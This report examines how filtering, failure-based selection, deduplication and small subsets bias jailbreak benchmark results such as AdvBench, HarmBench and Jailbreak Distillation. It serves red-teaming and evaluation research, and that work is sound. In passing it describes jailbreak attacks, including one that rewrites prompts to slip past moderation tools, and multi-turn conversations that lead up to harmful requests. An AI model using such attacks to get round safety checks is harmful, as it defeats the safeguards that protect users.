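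Wang and colleagues say that this was not a sampling choice, because they kept everything the current tool classifies as harmful. It is still selection for measurement purposes, since 63 prompts had no chance of inclusion. It also makes the test hard to repeat. If the tool changes, another team applying the same rule to the same 520 prompts could get a different list and a different ASR, even with the same attack and model. Publishing the prompts and the tool's version solves this.

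The discarded prompts make up 12% of AdvBench, which limits how much removing them can change the ASR. If an attack succeeded on 80% of the flagged prompts, its ASR on all 520 would be between 70% (if it failed on every discarded prompt) and 82% (if it succeeded on all of them).

The direction of the effect is harder to predict. Moderation tools respond largely to wording, so the discarded prompts are probably a mix of fairly harmless requests and discreetly worded harmful ones. Models tend to answer both kinds, so dropping them should lower the baseline. It should also favour attacks that disguise a request's wording, as any list of overtly worded prompts does.

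Whether the filter is appropriate depends on what the study is meant to measure. OTTER is an attack that rewrites prompts to lower their moderation scores, so it makes sense to test it on prompts the tool would otherwise catch. The same filter would be a mistake in a test of a whole chatbot that uses the tool to block requests before they reach the model, because it removes the 63 prompts that get past the tool without any attack. If the model answered 30 of them, the chatbot's true baseline on AdvBench would be 5.8%, but on the filtered list it would be zero.

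### Keeping prompts on which models failed

Developers collect prompts that their models handle badly partly because easier tests stop being informative. In GPT-5's system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI said that its recent models passed the standard test of forbidden requests almost perfectly. It described the test as "relatively saturated" and no longer useful for detecting small improvements. For later models, including GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported results on a harder set built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. It warned that error rates on this set don't represent average traffic.

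A prompt can enter such a set because it is difficult or because the model happened to fail that time. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

Suppose an attack's success probabilities across a pool of prompts follow a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.5 and 4.5, the mean is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.5) = 0.10, with most prompts near zero and a few much higher. A team tries each prompt once and keeps those on which the attack succeeds.

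On the trial that selected them, the kept prompts have a success rate of 100% by definition. To find the rate on a fresh trial, note that each prompt's inclusion probability here equals its success probability, so π = p. The selection formula from the start then gives

rate on a fresh trial = mean(p) + Var(p) ÷ mean(p) = 0.10 + 0.015 ÷ 0.10 = 0.25.

The rise from 10% to 25% is real, because the filter did find prompts that are easier to attack. The remaining 75 points, from 25% to 100%, were luck and disappear when the prompts are tried again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The size of the real rise depends on how much the success probability varies across the pool. If every prompt had a 10% chance of success, the success rate on a new attempt would fall back to 10%. If the attack always worked on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, the rate would stay at 100%.

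A developer who ignores this can mistake chance for improvement. If the developer collects the prompts on which an old model failed and tests a new model on them, even an unchanged copy of the old model will appear to have fixed three quarters of the failures. Running the old model again on the same prompts removes this error.

The refusal filter has a milder version of the problem. If the same Beta distribution describes a model's compliance with plain requests, the model will comply on a second try with an average of 8.3% of the prompts it refused the first time. An "attack" that only repeated the request would therefore score 8.3% on a list whose baseline is supposedly zero. Sending the plain requests again alongside the attack would reveal the nonzero baseline.

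### Why the filter model and its relatives suffer

Even with fresh responses, the list is not fair to every model, because it was selected for the weak points of the model used for filtering (the filter model), which other models only partly share. Let ρ be the correlation, across prompts, between a second model's success probabilities and the filter model's. If the two models' probabilities have the same mean and spread, the second model's expected success rate on the kept prompts is 0.10 + 0.15 × ρ.

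| Model, tested on the kept prompts | ρ | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter model, first trial | – | 100% |
| Filter model, fresh trial | 1 | 25% |
| Close relative | 0.8 | 22% |
| Distant model | 0.4 | 16% |

All of these models are equally safe on the full pool, with a jailbreak success rate of 10%. On the filtered list, the distant model seems clearly safer than the filter model. If a company builds a test set from the failures of its older models, a newer model with different weaknesses could also seem safer than it is.

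Researchers studied this effect in ordinary language tests before jailbreak benchmarks existed. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) examined AFLite, a method for removing test items that models can solve through accidental cues. AFLite uses a partly trained model to turn each item into a list of numbers. It then trains simple classifiers on random portions of the data, has them predict the answers to the rest, and discards the items they most often get right. It repeats this until few easy items remain. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, filtering cut model accuracy from 92% to 62%, while human performance stayed high. Le Bras and colleagues took this as evidence that the original scores had overstated what the models could do.

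A year later, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied how such filtering affects model comparisons in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four test sets with each of 18 models, then ranked all 18 on every filtered version. Stronger filter models generally produced harder tests, but the rankings changed with the filter model. A model tested on a set that its own base model had filtered usually fell several places in the rankings, and never rose.

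Some of the reordering was probably noise. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter, where guessing would give about 33%. With scores this close together, a few answers can change the ranking. But noise does not explain why the filter model's relatives in particular fell. The models tested were small classifiers choosing from fixed labels, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots and jailbreaks.

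Phang and colleagues also found that the filtered tests over-represented items on which human annotators disagreed. Jailbreak lists carry a similar risk, because a filter that keeps prompts where the attack appears to succeed also keeps those the judge wrongly marked as successes. If an attack truly succeeds on 5% of 1,000 prompts, a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% will mark 45 real successes and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the prompts kept will be errors. A fresh trial may not expose these errors, since the same judge can misread a similar response in the same way.

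Keeping the prompts that models answer also raises the share of harmless ones. If someone kept only the JailbreakRadar prompts that a typical model answers without an attack, the six high-baseline categories would grow from 38% of the list to 77%. People need to read the prompts and responses that pass such a filter, and this matters more as the filter becomes more selective.

### Jailbreak Distillation

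A recent benchmark applies failure-based selection directly to jailbreaks. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, started from the 200 standard HarmBench requests and used existing attacks to turn each into many attacked prompts. They created these prompts with four small development models, two from the Llama family and one each from Gemma and OLMo, and recorded which models each prompt broke. From this pool they chose 500 prompts under four rules:

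- RandomSelection draws prompts at random.
- RankBySuccess keeps the prompts that broke the most development models and settles ties at random.
- BestPerGoal goes through the base prompts in turn, each time adding the attacked version that breaks the most models not yet broken for that request.
- CombinedSelection takes the most successful version of each base prompt, then fills the remaining places by RankBySuccess.

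They then tested the lists on ten other models. The table gives the results for single-message attacks. Two models count as "told apart" if the 95% confidence intervals of their success rates do not overlap.

| Rule | Mean ASR, ten held-out models | Pairs of models told apart | Base prompts represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomSelection | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 190 of 200 |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 155 of 200 |
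| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 200 of 200 |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 34 of 45 | 200 of 200 |

RankBySuccess raised the success rate by 29 points over random selection. The ten models played no part in the selection, so luck on the selecting trial can't explain the increase. The filter found prompts that are easier to attack with in general. Zhang and colleagues wanted this because they consider a high success rate across models a strength in a benchmark.

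Selecting prompts this way helps with finding failures. For estimating how often these attacks work, the 29 points are selection bias, and 53.1% is the better estimate. The ten models complied with 18.4% of HarmBench requests without any attack, and nearly half of the 63-point rise from there to 81.8% comes from the choice of prompts. RankBySuccess also dropped 45 of the 200 base prompts entirely, presumably those on which the attacks did worst, so it covers fewer harms than its source.

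The selected prompts were also worse at separating the models. When nearly every prompt jailbreaks nearly every model, the differences between models shrink. One of the ten, a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers (a defence that disrupts harmful output inside the network), had an ASR of only 7.0%, so the other nine averaged about 90%. In the version with attacks spread over several messages, however, RankBySuccess raised the ASR from 46.0% to 77.5% and separated slightly more pairs of models than random selection did.

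Zhang and colleagues also report that the benchmark jailbroke every model in a second group of 13, which excludes the circuit-breaker model, more than 60% of the time. None of the development models had such a defence, so the filter could not favour prompts that get past it.

Jailbreak success rates were mostly higher for the 13 models than the average for the four development models, even though filtering should raise the rates of the models used for it. But one of the four was Llama 2, which is unusually cautious and lowers that average. It would be more informative to compare each development model's rate on the selected prompts with its rate on random ones, using fresh responses.

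Zhang and colleagues checked for family bias by rebuilding the benchmark without the Llama models, then without the Gemma model, and retesting other models from those families.

| Family left out of the filter | Model tested | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% |
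| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% |

Only Gemma 2 changed rank, by one place. All four rates fell, as they would if the filter had penalised models related to the development models, but each fall is small enough to be sampling error. Removing any development model also weakens the filter, so unrelated models might have scored slightly lower too. A large family bias looks unlikely here, perhaps because a prompt had to jailbreak models from several families to rank near the top.

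They also checked whether the ranking of the ten models was stable. Rebuilding the list without any of its original prompts changed the order of 4 of the 45 pairs of models, and the other variations changed 1 to 3. This is good evidence that the procedure gives repeatable rankings. But every variant used RankBySuccess, so the check can't show whether success-based selection itself reorders the models. The natural way to test that is to compare these rankings with the ranking on the random list.

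### A test for filtering bias in JMedEthicBench

Filters can penalise the models that help to build a list, but they can also favour them. The filter in *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese benchmark of medical ethics, may have had this effect. Five language models each wrote ten harmful questions for each of 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association, 3,350 in all. Five other models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, then answered the questions. The benchmark kept only the 1,935 questions that at least two of these five refused, according to a search for refusal phrases.

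This is a refusal filter, applied once using five models. It probably biases results in the opposite direction from a failure filter, because models that refuse the same things as those five should look safer than they are. Liu and colleagues turned the questions into three-message conversations that gradually lead up to the harmful request, and scored the responses from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

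To test for bias, they compared 15 models from the five filter families with three models from outside the process: Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2.

| Family | Models | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Outside models | 3 | 6.17 |

The filter families averaged about 7.3, roughly 1.1 points more than the outside models. A rank test that treated each model as one observation gave p = 0.30, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. Liu and colleagues point out that Gemini and DeepSeek scored below the outside models, although a general advantage should have raised the scores of all five families. They attribute the high scores of Claude and GPT to safety training that is strong in its own right.

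That explanation is plausible, but the test is too weak to rule out bias. With only three outside models, even a sizeable advantage could fail to reach significance. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gave a range of 0.03 to 2.11 points for the difference, so the advantage could be almost zero or large. The families also differ in how safe they are, so Gemini could have benefited from the filter and still scored below the outside models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the small control group and say they can't exclude some remaining effect.

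A better test would use the 1,415 rejected questions. Researchers could turn a random sample of them into conversations in the same way and run all 18 models on both the retained and rejected sets. If the filter favours its own model families, their lead over the outside models should be larger on the retained questions. Real differences in safety would appear in both sets, so they would largely cancel out when the two leads are compared.

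Another check compared models' scores on conversations written by their own family with their scores on conversations written by other families. After adjusting for each model's average and each question's difficulty, Gemini and Qwen models did about equally well on both, while Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by a Claude model. Writing the conversations evidently gave the Claude family no advantage and may have put it at a disadvantage.

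### When two filters act together

Filters can also create relationships between prompts that did not exist in the pool. For example, two attacks might each work on half of 400 prompts, independently of each other. Both would work on 100 prompts, only the first on another 100, only the second on another 100, and neither on the last 100. If a team keeps every prompt on which at least one attack works, 300 remain.

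On this list, each attack's success rate rises from 50% to 67%, and the second attack succeeds wherever the first fails. Trying both therefore breaks the model on every prompt in the list, although it fails on a quarter of the prompts in the full pool.

Epidemiologists call this collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes. Here, the variable is whether a prompt is on the list, and either attack can put it there. Among the listed prompts, the two causes appear related, because any prompt that one attack didn't put on the list must have been put there by the other.

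Requiring prompts to pass both filters is safer if the filters respond to unrelated features, but it can be worse if they respond to the same ones. JMedEthicBench kept only questions alarming enough for at least two of five models to refuse them. Other models then wrote the conversations, and Liu and colleagues discarded those that failed because of a refusal or a network fault. A question could therefore drop out for being too mild at the first stage or too alarming at the second.

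Filtering can create a correlation between properties that are uncorrelated in the original pool. Suppose each prompt is scored from 0 to 2 for the severity of the harm and from 0 to 2 for the bluntness of the wording, and all nine combinations are equally common, so the two scores are uncorrelated. Their sum measures how alarming the prompt is. The first filter keeps prompts with a sum of at least 2, and the second keeps prompts with a sum of at most 2. Either filter alone produces a correlation of −0.5 between severity and bluntness. Together they keep only prompts that are mild and blunt, medium on both, or severe and discreet, which produces a correlation of −1.

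On such a list, an attack that works best on mild requests would also appear to work best on blunt wording, even if wording had no effect on it. The real filters are less exact, and nobody has measured how much they distort the medical questions. The risk is greatest when a study breaks down its results by features that also influenced which prompts passed the filter.

### When filtering is justified

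Unfiltered lists can be nearly useless for comparing very safe models. If two models fail on 1% and 2% of 400 prompts, the expected counts are 4 and 8, and the gap is only about 1.2 times its standard error. If a filter raised both rates twentyfold, to 20% and 40%, the gap would be more than six times its standard error, with no increase in the number of prompts. (Choosing prompts for how sharply they separate models, and not just for how often models fail, can do this more efficiently.)

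Filtering also saves money, because some attacks need many queries or a lot of computing time for each prompt, and running them on requests the model answers anyway is wasteful. Jailbreak Distillation runs the expensive attacks once, on small models, and can then send the same 500 prompts to every new model. This also gives every model the same test, whereas an attack that searches for a new prompt each time may involve more searching or better luck on one model than on another.

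Filtering also does no harm when the study is specifically about the kind of prompts that the filter keeps. For example, a test of whether an attack overcomes refusals needs prompts that the model refuses without the attack. *JailMeter* (2026) used a filter for a different purpose, to test judges. It sent 660 jailbreak prompts to GPT-4o mini and dropped every response that contained a phrase like "I'm sorry", on the grounds that these cases were too easy for most judges. It then labelled 330 of the remaining responses by hand.

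That is reasonable for comparing judges on difficult responses, but a judge's accuracy on this set doesn't carry over to a normal experiment. In the test by Wan and colleagues, nearly all of the moderation tool's false alarms on Llama 3 were responses with refusal phrases, so a set without such phrases would have excluded most of them.

Failure-based lists are most reliable when the models used for filtering are not among those being compared, or at least when they come from several unrelated families. The final results should come from fresh responses, and all models should be tested on the same prompts. Testing a random sample of the discarded prompts also helps, because results from the kept prompts alone cannot show how often the attack succeeds on the prompts the filter removed. If it rarely succeeds on them, the success rate on the kept prompts greatly overstates the rate for the full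 pool. Averaging the rates for the kept and discarded prompts, weighted by the size of each group, gives an estimate for the full pool.

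## Duplicate prompts and how removing them changes the result

A list can pass every filter and still contain many versions of the same request. *SmoothLLM* (2023), a paper on a jailbreak defence, noted soon after AdvBench appeared that 24 of its 520 prompts are about bombs, almost all of them about how to build one. The way Zou and colleagues built AdvBench helps to explain this. They gave a language model five random examples at a time, asked for ten new requests, and repeated the process until they had about 500. A model that gets nearly the same instructions fifty times will tend to repeat itself, and stock phrases like "without getting caught" add to the overlap.

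Repeated requests pull the measured success rate towards whatever happens on those requests. They also make the rate look more precise than it is.

### Finding near-duplicates

A list of 520 prompts contains 134,940 pairs, too many to compare by eye. Researchers therefore use an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compare two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Then they choose a threshold, count every pair above it as duplicates, group the duplicates and keep one prompt from each group.

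Golchin and Wetter looked for near-duplicates in AdvBench and the 200 standard HarmBench requests, using a small embedding model made for comparing sentences. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one near-duplicate in the same set.

| Similarity threshold | AdvBench (520) | HarmBench (200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | about 89% | 16% |
| 0.90 | over 60% | 0% |
| 0.95 | over 45% | 0% |
| 0.99 | over 11% | 0% |

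The experiments used a threshold of 0.90, which cut AdvBench to 207 prompts and removed none from HarmBench. The share of prompts that have a near-duplicate is larger than the share that merging removes, because one prompt from each group stays. If the 45% of prompts with a near-duplicate at 0.95 were all in pairs, merging would shorten the list by only about 23%.

### Are mathematics problems a fair comparison?

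To judge whether these figures are high, Golchin and Wetter ran the same check on random subsets of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, matching the sizes of the two safety sets. At a threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the 520 math problems were unique, compared with about 11% of AdvBench. Among 200 math problems, 3.5% had a near-duplicate, compared with 16% in HarmBench.

The researchers call the comparison with ordinary schoolwork lenient. They argue that real attacks should be unlike everyday prompts, so a safety set should contain less repetition than a schoolwork set. But attacks can be unlike everyday prompts and still be like each other, as five hundred copies of one very strange attack would be.

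The comparison may also exaggerate how often the safety sets repeat the same request. Each mathematics problem has its own story, names and objects, so two problems that need the same calculation can have quite different embeddings. A harmful request is often a single sentence with a stock opening such as "write a tutorial on how to", so requests for different things can have similar embeddings. Golchin and Wetter chose their embedding model partly to reduce this problem, but they don't show how much it helped. The comparison shows that AdvBench's wording is very repetitive, but it is weaker evidence about how often AdvBench tests a model on the same thing twice.

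HarmBench is a better comparison for AdvBench because its standard requests are also short and harmful. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, 16% of them have a near-duplicate, compared with 89% in AdvBench. AdvBench has more prompts, which gives each one more chances of a match, but increasing a set of mathematics problems from 200 to 520 raised the share with near-duplicates only from 3.5% to about 6%, so most of the gap between AdvBench and HarmBench must have another cause.

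### How repetition shifts the average

Suppose a list has 40 near-copies of one request, on which an attack succeeds with probability 0.1, and 60 distinct requests, on which it succeeds with probability 0.5. The expected ASR is

(40 × 0.1 + 60 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 0.34.

Merging the copies leaves 61 prompts and an expected ASR of

(1 × 0.1 + 60 × 0.5) ÷ 61 = 0.49.

The attack and the model are the same in both cases. The selection formula from the start of the report covers this too, with the size of a group, m, in place of the inclusion probability:

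rate over all prompts − rate over groups = Cov(m, p) ÷ mean(m).

Here the covariance runs over the 61 groups, counting each distinct prompt as a group of one. The result is −0.15. If the attack had succeeded on 90% of the copies, the rate would have been 0.66 before merging and 0.51 after.

Golchin and Wetter say that duplication makes models look safer than they are. That would be true if models refuse the repeated requests unusually often, which is plausible for something as notorious as bomb-making. But they report results only for the merged list, so their experiment doesn't show whether merging raised or lowered the success rate, or by how much.

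*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, argues instead that duplication does not shift an average in expectation. This holds if the repeated questions are typical of the whole list, or if the target population contains the same repetition. Neither condition is certain to hold for FUSE's own set of 200 questions on biology, chemistry and laboratory safety. A check for shared strings of characters found 38 redundant questions, all from one collection of laboratory-protocol questions. Removing them would cut that collection's share of the set from 33% to 17%, which would change the average if models respond differently to protocol questions than to the rest.

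### How repetition overstates precision

Now suppose n prompts fall into equal groups of m. Each result has variance σ², two results in the same group have correlation ρ, and results in different groups are independent. The total for one group then contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

Var(group total) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Adding up all n ÷ m groups and dividing by n² gives the variance of the measured rate:

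Var(ASR) = (σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for n independent prompts. The second is the design effect, which survey statisticians use when they sample people in clusters, such as households. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

For 520 prompts in groups of five, with a within-group correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The effective sample size is 520 ÷ 3.4, or about 153. At a success rate of 50%, this raises the standard error from 2.2 percentage points (√(0.25 ÷ 520)) to 4.0 (√(0.25 ÷ 153)).

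Weak correlation can do as much harm if the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, where the design effect is again 3.4. Groups like these are common in safety tests because researchers often write prompts from a few templates. They also arise when researchers turn one base prompt into several attacked versions. For instance, the 500 prompts that RankBySuccess picked for Jailbreak Distillation came from only 155 base prompts.

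Duplicate prompts also make a result of zero failures weaker evidence that a model's failure rate is low. Kaur calculates that if a model fails on none of 520 independent prompts, its true failure rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If the prompts were 104 groups of five identical prompts, the same result would show only that the rate is below 2.8%.

All of this depends on ρ, and Kaur notes that almost no published safety disclosure reports either ρ or the effective sample size. Golchin and Wetter argue that one response is enough to test a whole group, which in effect assumes that ρ is 1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 variants of each underlying rule, and the correlation within rules (ρ) was close to 1, between 0.87 and 0.91 across 30 models. The design effect was about 40, which left an effective sample size of roughly 130. Accounting for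 this correlation increased the 95% margin of error for a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

Results on near-copies of harmful requests are probably less correlated than that. Small changes of wording can turn a refusal into an answer, and an attack that searches for a new string for every prompt adds some randomness to each result. The correlation also varies by attack and model, so researchers have to estimate it from each set of results.

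Groups are rarely equal in size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the average group size as a reasonable approximation for m, but this can be far too optimistic when a few groups are large. FUSE counts its 200 questions as 162 distinct ones and concludes that the usual interval is too narrow by a factor of √(200 ÷ 162) = 1.11. But its largest groups hold 12, 9 and 7 questions, and the questions in each group move the average together. The exact formula replaces m with Σm² ÷ Σm, the average size of the group that a randomly chosen question belongs to. For FUSE that is 2.43, compared with a plain average of 1.23. If copies always gave the same result, the interval for the average over all 200 questions would be too narrow by a factor of √2.43, or 1.56, and the effective sample size would be 82. Deleting the 38 redundant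 questions would then make the average more precise, raising the effective sample size to 162, because the average would no longer depend so heavily on a few questions.

### Merging is also a selection

Duplicates can be merged, but only after deciding how similar two prompts must be to count as duplicates. Golchin and Wetter say no threshold is universally accepted, and use 0.90. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which generates variants of mathematics problems, uses 0.85 and describes it as widely recognised. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which searched training data for copies of test questions, arrived at a practical threshold between 0.5 and 0.6. These thresholds come from different kinds of text and different procedures, so one that works in one setting may fail in another.

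The choice of threshold matters a good deal for HarmBench, where 32 of the 200 standard requests have a near-duplicate at 0.85 and none do at 0.90. The contamination study suggests a better way to choose. It estimated how often pairs at each level of similarity were real duplicates, and found that fewer than 1% of pairs below 0.35 were. For harmful requests, researchers could have people label a sample of pairs at each level and set the threshold where most pairs are requests for the same thing.

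The result also depends on how duplicates are grouped. Suppose prompts A and B have a similarity of 0.91, B and C also have 0.91, but A and C have only 0.84. At a threshold of 0.90, a rule that groups all prompts connected by a chain of duplicate pairs puts all three together, although A and C don't count as duplicates of each other. In a list full of short, similar sentences, such chains could put a large part of a topic into one group.

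Merging prompts by topic can also remove unusual requests. *SmoothLLM* lists 24 bomb prompts, and one of them is about getting a bomb onto a plane undetected, which is a different crime from making one. Keeping one of the 24 at random would remove that request 23 times out of 24.

Removing duplicates can also discard information about how often a theme occurs. If a developer collects requests from actual misuse and a tenth of them concern the same fraud, merging them would hide how common that fraud is. This is a weak reason to keep the duplicates in AdvBench, where their number reflects what a language model happened to write. Giving every group of duplicates the same weight also creates a bias, because a topic that people can phrase in many ways will still form many groups and count for more than an equally serious topic with one standard phrasing.

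### The 50-prompt AdvBench subset

Many papers avoid AdvBench's repetition by using a fixed subset of 50 prompts. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) created the subset for *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, the paper that introduced the PAIR attack. They pointed to the 24 bomb prompts and selected 50 prompts to represent the scope of the full set "while minimizing duplicates and out-of-scope behaviors". They gave no similarity measure or threshold and did not define "out-of-scope", so another team could not rebuild the subset from this rule.

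Later papers make a stronger claim for the same selection. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls the 50 prompts distinct, and Nguyen and colleagues say the subset removes duplicates and near-duplicates. Yet the list printed in the 2024 paper still has at least two prompts that ask how to make a bomb, one of which specifies household items. Bomb prompts make up 4.6% of AdvBench, so a random draw of 50 prompts would contain 2.3 of them on average. For this topic, the careful selection did little better than chance.

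The subset also can't represent every distinct request, because AdvBench still has 207 groups at a threshold of 0.90. A success rate on these 50 prompts is therefore hard to interpret as an estimate of the rate on AdvBench, with or without its duplicates. The subset is more useful for comparing attacks across papers, since each attack is tested on the same prompts.

*HarmLevelBench* (2024) makes the opposite complaint, that the pruned set has close to one query per topic and is therefore more prone to noise. This is a drawback of pruning, because when one prompt represents a whole topic, an odd phrasing or a lucky response decides that topic's result.

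*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) says that the field has no common method for building prompt lists, and that earlier benchmarks differed in how they handled deduplication, among other steps. For this benchmark, two reviewers picked 24 prompts from 75 candidates in each of 11 hazard categories, favouring short and direct ones. The published procedure includes no separate check for duplicates, although the reviewers may well have avoided obvious repeats.

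### Choosing prompts with a similarity graph

*Consistent and Distinctive* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic method. It treats each prompt as a point and draws a line between any two prompts that are too similar. An algorithm then looks for the largest set of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. In the earlier example with prompts A, B and C, this method would drop B and keep A and C, while grouping by links would keep only one of the three.

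They tested the method on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, using scores from 66 models. They varied the embedding model, the distance measure, the threshold and the algorithm, which gave 2,563 versions. In 16% of these, the model ranking correlated below 0.95 with the ranking on the full benchmark. About 85% of those cases came from the two thresholds that removed the most prompts. At a milder threshold that removed around 40% of prompts, the average correlation was 0.992. The share of changed rankings also depended on the embedding model, ranging from 12.5% for one to 24.3% for another.

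Kjorvezir and colleagues argue that a changed ranking can be an improvement, because the full benchmark may give too much weight to some kinds of question. That is possible, but a ranking can also change because fewer prompts remain, and random subsets of the same size would be a useful control for this. Repeated runs of the algorithm give nearly identical rankings, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that its rankings are more accurate. The paper is also inconsistent about whether lines join similar prompts or distant ones. If they join distant ones, the method would select prompts that resemble each other, so the results support using it to remove duplicates only if the lines join similar prompts.

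The warnings from Kjorvezir and colleagues apply directly to jailbreak tests. Someone who had already seen the scores could easily try many settings and publish the subset that favours a particular model, since there are about 640 versions of each benchmark to choose from. They recommend fixing and publishing all the settings before testing any model. They also warn that heavy pruning may discard rare prompts that matter most for safety.

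### Deleting copies or keeping them

Researchers can correct the average for duplicates without deleting any by giving each prompt a weight of 1 ÷ m, where m is the number of prompts in its group of duplicates. Every group then counts equally. In the earlier example, this gives the same expected rate as merging, 0.49, but bases the result for the repeated request on 40 attempts instead of one.

To correct the precision, they use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adapts from the social sciences. For an unweighted average s̄ of n scores,

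(clustered SE)² = (naive SE)² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different prompts in the same group. If the average is 50% and an attack succeeds on all five prompts in a group, each of the 20 products is 0.25, and the standard error grows. If it succeeds on three and fails on two, the products add up to −1, and the group slightly reduces the standard error. The data thus determine how far the copies count as separate evidence, and nobody has to assume a value for ρ. When every group has equal weight, the calculation is simpler still: work out the success rate for each group and treat those rates as the data.

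The options compare as follows for 104 groups of five prompts with a correlation of 0.6 and a success rate of 50%.

| Method | Prompts tested | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, ignore the groups | 520 | 520 (overstated) | 2.2 points (too small) |
| Keep all, use clustered errors | 520 | 153 | 4.0 points |
| Keep one per group | 104 | 104 | 4.9 points |

Deleting copies loses about a third of the information in this case, but it is still the better choice when the number of tests is limited. With only 104 tests, 104 distinct prompts have an effective sample size of 104, while 104 prompts in groups of five have one of about 31.

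Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. AdvBench has 207, but a test built from a dozen templates would have too few. For small sets of grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that a Bayesian model that includes the groups is better suited. Another option is to use a bootstrap that resamples whole groups instead of single prompts, and the software library *evalci* (2026) includes one.

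The method of accounting for clustering also needs checking. In simulations with 250 groups of 8 to 24 questions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that clustered standard errors averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones. An earlier version of the experiment used a mixed-effects model, a common alternative, which estimated the variation between groups as zero and so did not account for the clustering.

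Weights and clustered errors still depend on how researchers define the groups, so researchers still have to choose a threshold. But if they have tested every prompt, they can regroup the saved results at thresholds of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 and report how much the success rate changes, without running the attack again. If they deleted the copies before testing, they would have to test those copies to make the same comparison.

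## Small subsets and the mix of harm categories

Even without duplicates, running a full list of prompts takes a lot of compute. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Position*, a critique of safety testing first released in March 2025, that GCG at its default settings needs 256,000 forward passes (runs of text through the model) per prompt. For the 400 text prompts in HarmBench, that comes to about 100 million passes for a single model. PAIR, one of the attacks that need less compute, can still take 60,000 passes per prompt.

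Some researchers test on only part of a prompt list. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations, including some of their own, that used only 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. Researchers usually choose a subset to save computing time, focus on harder prompts or leave out bad ones. Many papers explain the selection poorly or not at all.

Testing on a subset of prompts saves one team money, but if that team doesn't document which prompts it used, the next team has to spend more. Anyone who wants to compare a new attack with the published one has to rerun the published attack on a new list of prompts, often after rebuilding the code. Nobody can check whether a defence was tested on prompts that its developers also used to train it.

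### What 50 or 150 prompts can show

Suppose a team draws n prompts at random from the target population and runs an attack once on each. If the attack's success rate in the population is p, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of the measured rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The standard error is 4.08 percentage points, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval runs from 0.417 to 0.583. These limits come directly from the binomial distribution. The lower limit is the true success rate at which 75 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 75 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The attack might therefore fail on most requests in the population or succeed on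 most of them.

The next table applies the simpler approximation, 1.96 standard errors, to a success rate of 50%. The last column shows how far apart two such rates must be to differ significantly at the 5% level, if each comes from its own random list of prompts.

| Prompts | 95% margin of error | Gap needed between two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15.5 points | 22 points |
| 50 | ±13.9 points | 20 points |
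| 100 | ±9.8 points | 14 points |
| 159 | ±7.8 points | 11 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | 7 points |

Testing both attacks on the same prompts can reduce the gap needed, but duplicates in the list widen the margins.

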